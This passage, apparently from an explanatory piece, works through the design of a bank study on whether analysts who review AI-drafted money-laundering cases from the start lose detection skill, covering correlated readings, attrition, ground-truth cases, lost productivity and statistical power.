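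Readings by the same analyst are correlated, because a good analyst tends to do well on all of them. If each analyst reads 20 wrong drafts and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the bank needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many readings as it would if they were independent. That is about 493 readings, or 25 analysts, per group. If the correlation is 0.2, it needs 41 analysts per group. At a correlation of 0.1, giving each analyst 40 wrong drafts instead of 20 would only reduce the number of analysts from 25 to 21, so it is better to recruit more people than to test the same people for longer.

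If a third of the analysts leave within two years, each group needs to start with 38 to end with 25. The bank should check whether those who left were better or weaker than those who stayed, since that could create a difference between the groups or hide one. Few banks take on 76 first-level analysts at once, but several could pool their results if each randomised its own recruits.

The hardest part of designing a test is finding cases with known answers. A bank rarely finds out who was laundering money, so it can't treat an investigator's decision on an old file as the correct answer. It could instead use invented customers, past cases settled by documents or a conviction, or files on which several senior investigators independently agreed. Invented files may be too neat, cases that end in conviction are rare and unusual, and senior investigators can all be wrong in the same way. Using some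 of each would at least show whether the result depends on the type of case.

Six months of unaided work also greatly reduces the number of cases closed. At three hours a case, each analyst in that group closes 50 cases a month instead of 300. For 25 analysts, this comes to 37,500 fewer cases over the six months, which one analyst reviewing AI drafts would need about ten years to close. Three months would halve the loss but might be too short to teach much. A bank could begin with the tests alone, which would measure its current staff's catch rate but wouldn't show what caused it.

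The test at six months compares analysts who have worked unaided with analysts who have only seen drafts. By 24 months, both groups have spent at least a year and a half on drafts, so a remaining gap would suggest that the benefit of early practice lasts. If the gap has closed, the earlier scores will show whether the drafts-first group caught up or the other group lost skill.

A finding of no significant difference would not rule out a loss of skill. With 25 analysts in each group, the margin of error on the difference in catch rates is about 10 percentage points either way, so a bank that measured equal rates could still be missing a real loss of nearly that size.
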